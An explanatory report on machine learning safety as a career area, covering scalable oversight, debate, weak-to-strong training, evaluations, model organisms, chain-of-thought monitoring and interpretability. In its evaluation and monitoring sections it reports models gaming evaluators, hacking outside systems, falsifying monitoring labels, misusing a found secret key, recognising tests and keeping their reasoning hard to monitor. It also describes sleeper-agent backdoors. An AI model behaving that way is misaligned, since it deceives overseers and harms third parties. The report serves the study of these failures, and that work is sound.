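# Machine learning as a research area for effective altruists: which problems and skills matter most

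## Why effective altruists turned to machine learning

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which software improves with experience, and today's leading AI systems are all built with it. Since the mid-2010s, many effective altruists have treated advanced AI as a global catastrophic risk, meaning one that could seriously harm people worldwide. Some also consider it an existential risk, meaning one that threatens extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people in and around the movement, has for about a decade urged those with quantitative skills to consider machine learning research, though its advice on how to get into that research has changed considerably.

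### How effective altruists compare problems

The comparison uses three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem entirely, tractability is how far extra work moves it, and neglectedness is how few people (or how little money) it already has. Holden Karnofsky devised an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into arithmetic in late 2014. 80,000 Hours adopted the arithmetic in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. Each factor is a ratio:

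- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

For example, suppose 100 people work on a problem, solving each 1% of it does 10,000 units of good, and doubling the effort would solve a further 10%. One more person increases resources by 1%, which solves another 0.1% of the problem and does 1,000 units of good. If 1,000 people were already working on it, one more would increase resources by only 0.1% and do 100 units of good. This assumes diminishing returns, because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities.

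Because real problems differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. It advises readers to use the totals only to compare problems. It also adds a bonus for personal fit. It says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, which is worth two to four points.

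The scoring framework has weaknesses that affect the rest of this report. A problem's score depends on how broadly it is defined. A well-chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, nearly always scores higher than the broad one that contains it, such as global health, and the same is true of a subfield of machine learning compared with "AI safety". Work that people do for other reasons also complicates the scoring. For example, a company that fixes a misbehaving product to please its customers may solve part of a safety problem by accident. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and lowers the tractability score instead, which is consistent but hard to do well. Tractability is mostly a guess anyway, because it requires a forecast. Neglectedness is only one reason an extra person's work might achieve a lot, so an analyst who could estimate that person's impact directly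 would not need it.

The case for AI was roughly that the problem is enormously important if the risk is existential, and that it was highly neglected. *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours' main career review on the subject, put the field at around 300 people in 2022. The organization calls the problem "moderately" tractable, but adds that this is highly uncertain.

### Machine learning in outline

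A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, as 80,000 Hours explained in *Machine Learning PhDs* (2017), the programmer chooses the rules by which the software learns. The software's behaviour results from that learning.

Most modern systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple transformation and passes the answer to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training procedure works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Whatever the network has learned is stored in the weights, which no person wrote and whose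 function no one can simply read off.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its first stage of training, pretraining, uses a loss function that penalises wrong guesses about the next word or word fragment across a huge body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions, and helps turn a text predictor into an assistant. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, then the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This loop repeats until the task is finished.

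The safety problem arises because the loss or the reward is a stand-in for what people actually want. Jan Leike, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, gave an example to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. His team and researchers at OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in a formula. So a person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to imitate those choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to score well with the predictor. This worked while the person kept giving feedback, but after the feedback stopped, the robot sometimes moved in ways unlike any the predictor had been trained on. The predictor still produced confident rewards, but they were now meaningless,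 and the robot learned what Leike called "really weird things".

Nobody comes to harm from a bad backflip, but the gap between the score and the intention doesn't depend on the task being trivial.

### How the career advice changed, 2014 to 2026

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people, pursuing a badly chosen goal, would tend to acquire resources and resist attempts to change or stop it, since both help with almost any goal. This argument is about agents in general, and it gives machine learning researchers little to work on. Funders consulted people who might know more. Open Philanthropy published notes of conversations held in February 2014 with Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. It also talked informally with two of its own advisers, Dario Amodei, then at Baidu, and Jacob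 Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell said it had paused most of its inquiry when it learned of a conference on the subject, which its staff attended.

By December 2015 there was enough demand for career advice that 80,000 Hours published *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015). The guide deferred to Bostrom, GiveWell and others on whether the cause was sound. It listed strategy and forecasting alongside technical research, counted an interest in philosophical questions as a sign of fit, and warned that academics did not yet respect the field. It described a PhD as a natural next step that people could sometimes skip.

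"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which Amodei and Steinhardt wrote with four others, appeared in June 2016. It set superintelligence aside and described five problems that could lead an ordinary machine learning system, such as a cleaning robot, to do harm its designers never intended. The robot might knock over a vase because its reward depends only on the mess on the floor (side effects), or cover the mess so that it no longer detects it (reward hacking). The other three problems were how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, how to let it experiment without causing a disaster, and how to keep it reliable in conditions that differ from its training. Researchers could run experiments on all five with existing systems, whatever they thought of Bostrom's arguments, so in the framework's terms the paper was an argument about tractability.

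The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had approached AI risk largely through mathematics and logic, was also moving toward machine learning. At the EA Global conference that year, it presented an agenda based on the premise that future general AI may have much in common with present machine learning. The talk is written up as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

The advice to get a doctorate became firmer in the same period. Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, a reading list for 80,000 Hours, called a PhD "usually a prerequisite" for a research job. He told students to prefer mathematics and theory to applied courses, and to build expertise in machine learning before turning to safety, perhaps in the last year or two of the degree. The 2017 profile of machine learning PhDs made a broader career case for the degree, citing a shortage of people able to do safety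 research, the usefulness of the skill in policy, medicine and many other fields, and well-paid industry jobs as a fallback. It listed as drawbacks four to six years on low pay and the strain on many students' mental health, and noted that most industry jobs outside research did not require the degree.

The emphasis shifted toward engineering in November 2018, when Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* for 80,000 Hours. Safety teams were hiring people to build and run experiments. Some of those jobs required no machine learning, only the ability to pass something like a Google software interview. For the rest, Olsson thought a good programmer needed at least 200 hours of focused practice implementing and debugging known algorithms.

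Her case study was Daniel Ziegler, whom OpenAI's safety team hired after he and a housemate spent about six full-time weeks studying reinforcement learning. He read 20 to 30 papers and rebuilt a handful of the algorithms in them, spending two to ten days on each. 80,000 Hours noted that his PhD might have taken six years. One success is weak evidence that the route works in general, and Ziegler was atypical. He already had strong engineering skills, had left a doctorate at Stanford, and planned his study on the advice of Amodei, who led the team he joined. Still, other advisers were saying similar things. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), Carey, who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, thought that a couple of years as an engineer at Google plus an interest in AI gave someone a fair chance of getting into a top industry lab. According to a 2022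 update to Olsson's guide, the need for engineers was apparently even greater by then.

Training programmes then took over some of the purposes of a doctorate. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, ran an engineering bootcamp called MLAB, and ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) taught a similar curriculum. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship, a funded research placement, usually lasting a few months, in which working researchers mentor newcomers.

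Olsson's case for the first move away from the PhD rested on what the teams were hiring for, and had little to do with a belief that time was short. Once the problems had become experiments on existing models, someone had to write the code, and a doctorate is a slow way to learn to do that. A doctorate does give practice in choosing and running one's own research, and that part of the old advice survives. In its career review, 80,000 Hours still treats the PhD as practically the default for research leads, who set direction, and as unnecessary for most people who carry out the research.

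Urgency became a consideration later, and views on it within 80,000 Hours have differed. The same review argues that the decision to do a doctorate shouldn't depend much on when transformative AI arrives, because forecasts are uncertain, doctoral work can itself be useful, a student can drop out if the news changes, and good fit matters more than saving a few years. But the date it discussed was the end of the 2030s. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi that forecasters he rated highly saw about a 10% chance of AI research itself becoming automated that year. He also cited a 60% estimate from Jack Clark of Anthropic, the AI company Amodei went on to co-found, for the end of 2028, whereas a five-year doctorate begun in autumn 2026 would end in 2031.

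Todd's plan takes months and consists of doing a crash course of reading, talking to people at the organisations one might join, applying widely, including for fellowships, and completing a portfolio project. He wants more technical researchers, but says organisations also report shortages in operations and communications. His dates shouldn't be treated as settled. He gathered them largely in conversation, often with people who work at the AI companies, and one of his own three scenarios is a plateau lasting decades, in which a long training would be worthwhile.

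### Misalignment, misuse and accidents among many systems

"AI risk" covers several ways things could go wrong, and people who agree on the framework disagree about which one they should use to estimate its numbers.

The backflip example shows misalignment on a small scale. A misaligned system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. 80,000 Hours regards a severe form of this as the main source of worst-case risk, in which a capable system makes and carries out plans that take away people's influence over the future. Alignment research tries to get systems to pursue what people intend.

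Misuse occurs when an AI system does what its user asks and the user intends harm. A government could use AI to entrench itself, or a small group could get help with a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so preventing misuse is partly a contest with people who try to get round that training. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the contest already heavily favoured attackers in 2018. An attacker could fool an image classifier without having access to it. They could train their own network on the same data, then find a change to an image, too slight for the eye to notice, that made their network misclassify it. The altered image would often fool the original classifier too.

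Interactions among many AI systems can cause accidents even when no model is misaligned and no user is malicious. Each company's agents might act as that company intends, yet together they could still crash a market or gradually take decisions away from people without anyone choosing this. Research on cooperative AI studies these interactions. 80,000 Hours now lists gradual disempowerment, catastrophic misuse, power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration as separate problems.

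The subfields of machine learning do not correspond neatly to these risks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the work by what the researcher does: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. The first of these, robustness, helps both when an attacker doctors an input and when a reward predictor encounters something unfamiliar. Progress on one risk can increase another, since a model that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to a dictator. Todd told Qureshi that he still considers misalignment and loss of control probably the most important and neglected of the risks. Someone who expects developers to solve alignment anyway, for commercial reasons, would apply the same three factors and direct the next researcher to a different problem.

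## The case for working directly on the most capable models

Safety teams at AI companies, independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) work mainly on existing models. They expect the first systems able to cause a catastrophe to resemble today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. If they are right, many of the failures that would matter later already exist in milder forms, and researchers can find them now and test fixes on real models.

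In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) made the case on methodological grounds. They said that earlier alignment research either studied how to supervise systems smarter than people, but only through theory and toy problems, or experimented on current models without addressing that difficulty. They wanted a small version of the problem that they could experiment on repeatedly. Like the argument in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", this is an argument about tractability, and it fails if the small version doesn't resemble the real problem. Burns and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how superhuman models will be built.

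### Learning from human feedback

Research on scalable oversight addresses the difficulty they had in mind by developing methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot check unaided. The usual method for supervising language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the backflip method applied to text. People rate written answers instead of video clips, and the reward predictor, here called the reward model, stands in for the raters during training because asking a person every time would cost too much. The developers want correct answers, but the raters pick answers that look correct to them, and training optimizes for a prediction of what the raters would pick. These three targets hardly differ on easy questions.

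In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions about long passages and argue for each answer. Paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The researchers then trained the model with RLHF, using a reward model built from the ratings of ordinary chatbot users. After this training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the model was barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence.

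The result was similar for programming. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check each program. After the model was trained, their approval of its programs rose by 14.3 points, with little gain in correctness. The trained model wrote less readable code that passed the few simple tests people tend to try.

The models in this study were small even for 2024, and evaluators given a whole afternoon would catch more errors than those given three minutes. In the programming test, the researchers based the reward on two simple automatic checks because these resembled how the students worked. The percentages may therefore not apply to a frontier model, but the mechanism probably does, since it requires only a hurried judge and training that rewards the judge's approval.

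Human ratings also matter less for some tasks now than they did then. Developers can check code and mathematics automatically, and models have become very good at both. Progress has been slower in work such as creative writing or designing scientific experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that training for this kind of work still depends heavily on the judgement of human experts or other models.

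### Debate

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. If training rewards the winner, each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw when a debater points it out, even if it would never have found the flaw alone. This works only if false claims are harder to defend than true ones in these debates. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, because the judge in consultancy is in roughly the same position as a rater in ordinary RLHF.

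People do seem to benefit from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 participants across five experiments. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, in three turns each of at most 100 words. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. Roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, consultancy did not raise it, and panels of judges with weighted votes reached 65.3%.

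That is good evidence that debate moves people toward the truth, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time still gives a very noisy training signal, since a coin toss would score 50%. The researchers also say the benefit carries over to related questions the debaters never discussed, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant. An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a gain of 6.9% when people judged claims about COVID-19.

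Training a model takes far more judgements than people could supply, so the judge would usually be another model. The evidence for that arrangement is mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. In the COVID-19 study, model judges given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

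Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, a stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy in three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique. A single critique helped about as much as a full exchange of rebuttals, which would reduce the computation the method needs. Five pairs is a small sample, though. The researchers also needed answers a computer could verify so that they could score the judges, which meant studying the kind of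 work where people need oversight methods least.

The evidence so far concerns judging, and there is far less on whether training with debate produces better models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues call their result the first evidence that debate training makes models less prone to exploit flaws in their reward than ordinary training on AI feedback does. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which the debaters got better at mathematics and at fooling the judge. These methods may also weaken as the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised system widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which debate did best of four oversight games at a given gap, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

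### Weak-to-strong training

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor, while weak-to-strong training is meant to produce a good model even with a poor supervisor. Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training by using a small model to stand in for the human and a large one for the superhuman system.

Burns and colleagues first trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy, which they called the weak performance. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find the ceiling on its performance. The large model might have learned to copy the small model's mistakes. They hoped it would do better because a large pretrained model has already learned a lot about the task, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to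 do.

Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the large model closes, a score that later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses:

- recovery score = (result − weak baseline) ÷ (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose the small model scores 60 on a test, and the large model scores 72 after learning from the small model and 80 after learning from correct answers. The recovery score is (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that the large model did no better than the small one, and a score of 1 would mean that it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

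In the 2023 experiments, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and on language tasks GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss function that favored its own confident predictions over the weaker model's labels. No method worked on every task. Results were worst for training reward models, the task closest to how companies align their products.

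Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem could be harder. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, which may make human errors easy for them to imitate, whereas GPT-4 had no such training in imitating a small model. GPT-4's training data also included examples of people performing these same tasks, but nobody will have written down examples of superhuman work. The score also has a practical problem, because calculating the ceiling requires correct answers, and developers who had those wouldn't need a weak supervisor.

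The experiment now takes few enough resources to automate. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers at devising weak-to-strong methods. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the gains disappeared in production.

### Testing what models can do and what they tend to do

Researchers use evaluations to learn what methods like these need to fix. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries, such as finding an unknown security flaw. A tendency evaluation measures what it does when it has a choice, such as whether it attacks a computer outside its assignment. One success shows that a model has a capability, but failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.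 For tendencies, what matters is usually how often the model behaves a certain way, and the measured rate depends on which situations the testers thought to include.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), part of an annual catalogue of the field, lists 57 papers in which researchers attacked current models or provoked them to see what they would do, and 34 on capability evaluations. It describes the usual approach to capability tests as "low-n sampling of a vast latent space", meaning a handful of tries in an enormous range of possible situations.

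A small test can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p is 1%, that chance is about 0.049, so the model would still pass the test about 5% of the time. After 300 clean runs, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 clean runs, and a widely used model may handle that many tasks very quickly.

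The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three hundred repeats of one scenario say very little about a different scenario.

In an example from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI agents working on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI then added a honeypot, a target the model had no permission to attack, to some of the hardest exercises of that type. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did.

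UK AISI ran a similar test in its own simulation, in which a model struggles with a hacking challenge and finds that it can reach the internet. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It sometimes wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra had a perfect record in the other test, which a casual reader might mistake for this one.

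OpenAI's largest test of tendencies tried to solve the realism problem by using 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to a coding agent called Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last turn, then had both Sol and Astra produce a new final turn. A language model simulated the responses of the tools they called, so their actions couldn't damage anything real. A monitoring model then graded each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

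| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In one of the 34 cases, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

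A gap as large as 73 against 34 would rarely occur by chance, and the tasks are much closer to ordinary use than an invented scenario. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it judged misalignment by reading the models' written reasoning. The same document reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, and the published figures don't show how much.

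### Deliberately misaligned test models

Serious misalignment is still rare in ordinary use, so researchers build models with a known flaw to test their methods on. They call these "model organisms", after the laboratory animals that biologists study. Typically they fine-tune a model to misbehave under some condition, then check whether a detection method finds the flaw or a training method removes it. In the best-known example, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), researchers trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a particular trigger appeared in its input.

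Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know the right answer when they test whether a method can find it. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that ordinary training produces, and there is direct evidence of this. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had distinguished the sleeper agent's good behaviour from its bad with a score of 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When Wen and colleagues, in their 2024 study of human feedback, tried the same method on models that had learned to mislead evaluators through standard RLHF, it did no better than chance.

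Test models can still be useful even though one method failed, but success on a planted flaw should count only as a first step. A detector also has to work on flaws nobody planted, and examples of these are becoming easier to find. The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems.

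### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most frontier models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have a second model monitor this text and flag bad behavior. If a model writes that it will make a failing test pass by deleting the test, the monitor can read that plan directly instead of inferring it from the code.

OpenAI measures how well this works by showing one monitor only a model's reasoning, another only its actions, and a third both. The model performs tasks where researchers can independently establish what it did, and they compare each monitor's verdict with the facts. Work by Guan and colleagues in 2025, which OpenAI uses as the basis for its tests, found that monitors do much better when they see the reasoning than when they see only the actions, and better still when the reasoning is long. Actions alone often reveal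 a destructive act, but they are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that can't do the task.

### Test awareness and less readable reasoning

The main objection to all this work is that it may fail in the models for which it matters. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. If it also stops writing down its real reasons, developers lose their best way of noticing this. By 2025 this problem was its own research area. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counted 11 papers that year on whether models understand their situation, including whether they are in a test, and nine on sandbagging.

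The 2026 evidence is considerably more worrying. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage and found very little. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. This should lower confidence in similar results from other tests.

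OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, in large part because its reasoning is shorter and sometimes almost empty. Astra can also do more without written reasoning, and it has much better control over what it writes. OpenAI measured this control by giving models odd instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The question was trivia and may have needed no reasoning, which makes the result less impressive, but earlier models couldn't do even this.

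Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs the same layers of a network repeatedly, so that more of the computation can happen without any text. They worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and it is still investigating the cause.

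OpenAI replies that, in the Codex replay, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags after the company excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. It also notes that most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from experiments in which it was told to. OpenAI has found no sign that the model can hide substantial reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that require a lot of thought should still leave a trace. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a reconstructed copy of the company's systems, a sensitive monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught nearly every attempt, although the monitoring system OpenAI uses sometimes failed to treat an attempt as urgent enough to page the security team. The company says that beyond some limit, which it does not specify, it will not accept further losses in monitoring without new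 ways to show that a model is aligned.

The first reply is the weakest. Setting aside the tasks where a model mentions a test only helps if models mention every test they notice, and the complaint is that they write down less. The point about hidden reasoning is better, but the range of harmful things a model can do without writing anything is growing. UK AISI's results suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold. A model that misbehaves because it believes it is in a test can also do real harm. UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrote that parts of their environment were simulated and then attacked real systems.

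Defenders of working on current models can fairly add that only this kind of work could have revealed the problem, since nobody could have measured Astra's control over its reasoning by thinking about agents in general. OpenAI now wants methods that don't depend on the text, including ones that monitor a model's internal activity. Those methods draw on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Other researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design restrictions and checks that would let people use it without giving it the chance to do serious harm.

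### Daily tasks and skills

80,000 Hours describes empirical safety research as mostly programming and machine learning engineering. To run an evaluation, researchers build an environment where a model can misbehave without causing harm, write a grader to detect whether it did, run the test thousands of times and check whether differences between results are meaningful. Research on debate or human feedback can also require recruiting and paying people. Wen and colleagues' 2024 study took 150 hours of human evaluation.

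A lot of the work is reading transcripts. When OpenAI staff went through one of their monitoring tests by hand, they found that most of the misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, with no hidden reasoning. Someone who had looked only at the score would have drawn the wrong conclusion. So the job suits people who distrust their own results and don't mind checking tedious details, as well as people who can code.

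People who carry out the research need to be very good at software engineering. Research leads code less and need more theoretical understanding and research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments that turn out to be worthwhile. 80,000 Hours reports two rough tests of fit from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team was interested in engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both tests predate AI agents that can write and run experiments, so passing them with an agent's help is now weaker evidence of an applicant's ability.

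Access also limits how much of this work a newcomer can do. Weak-to-strong experiments work with any pair of models, including small ones, and involve no human participants. Elasky and colleagues ran much of their debate study on models that anyone can download. Replaying a company's internal traffic requires working there or getting the company's cooperation, and even established outside evaluators get limited time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them.

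## The case for understanding models before relying on them

A model might refuse to help with a fraud because it is averse to fraud or because it expects someone to check. Its test results would be the same either way, and the difference would show only when nobody was checking or once the model was capable enough to hide what it did. Interpretability researchers and theorists therefore share the premise that good behaviour in tests cannot show how a more capable system will behave, so people need to know why a model behaves as it does before they rely on it. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes this premise harder to dismiss.

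Interpretability researchers study existing models to find out why they behave as they do. Theorists ask what would have to be true of any system, including ones not yet built, for it to be safe. A reader can easily agree that we should understand models before relying on them and still doubt that either group can provide that understanding in time.

### Probes, features and circuits

Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with every input. Most interpretability research is an attempt to translate activations into something a person can read.

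The simplest tool is the linear probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents a statement as false. They run the model on a few thousand statements whose truth they know and record the activations at one layer. Then they fit a weight to each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for false statements and low for true ones. For a new statement, they calculate the sum and compare it with a threshold. This takes little enough computation to do for every answer a model gives, but the researchers have to know in advance what to look for. A probe may also pick up information that the model encodes but never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

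Researchers who don't know what to look for can train a sparse autoencoder. It addresses a problem that interpretability researchers call superposition. Models seem to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. They do this by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the numbers, and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a very large dictionary. Its standard loss function has two parts:

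- loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalises active features.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 4), and λ is 0.1. The dictionary has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Using A at strength 3 and B at strength 4 rebuilds the activation exactly, so the loss is 0.1 × 7, or 0.7. Using C alone at strength 5 also rebuilds it exactly, for a loss of 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. Using no features gives a loss of 3² + 4², or 25. Training therefore favours C, which gives the lowest loss of the three options.

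Even this example has two flaws that matter in practice. The first is that the penalty makes features look weaker than they are, because the loss is slightly lower, at 0.4975, when C has a strength of 4.95. The second, more serious flaw is that a short description of an activation may not be the one the model uses. If A stands for "French", B for "cooking" and C for something like "French cooking", the loss is lower for the single combined feature whether or not the model combines the two ideas.

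A circuit is a set of features, and the connections between them, that carry out one computation. To find one, researchers trace which earlier features strengthen or weaken later ones on a particular input. They then change a feature and check whether the output changes as they predicted. For example, a model might complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with a circuit that runs from "spins webs" to "spider" to "8". If it does, replacing the "spider" feature with the "ant" feature inside the model should change the output to "6".

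### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's Claude models, ran this test with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would alter the model's final-layer activations, both at that point in the text and at later points. They averaged the answer over 1,000 prompts, which gave one matrix per layer. The lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

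- word scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activation, J is the averaged matrix, "norm" is a rescaling step, and U is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one context, leaving words the model is disposed to say in general.

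For the spider sentence, the word "spider" scored highly at the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped in the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

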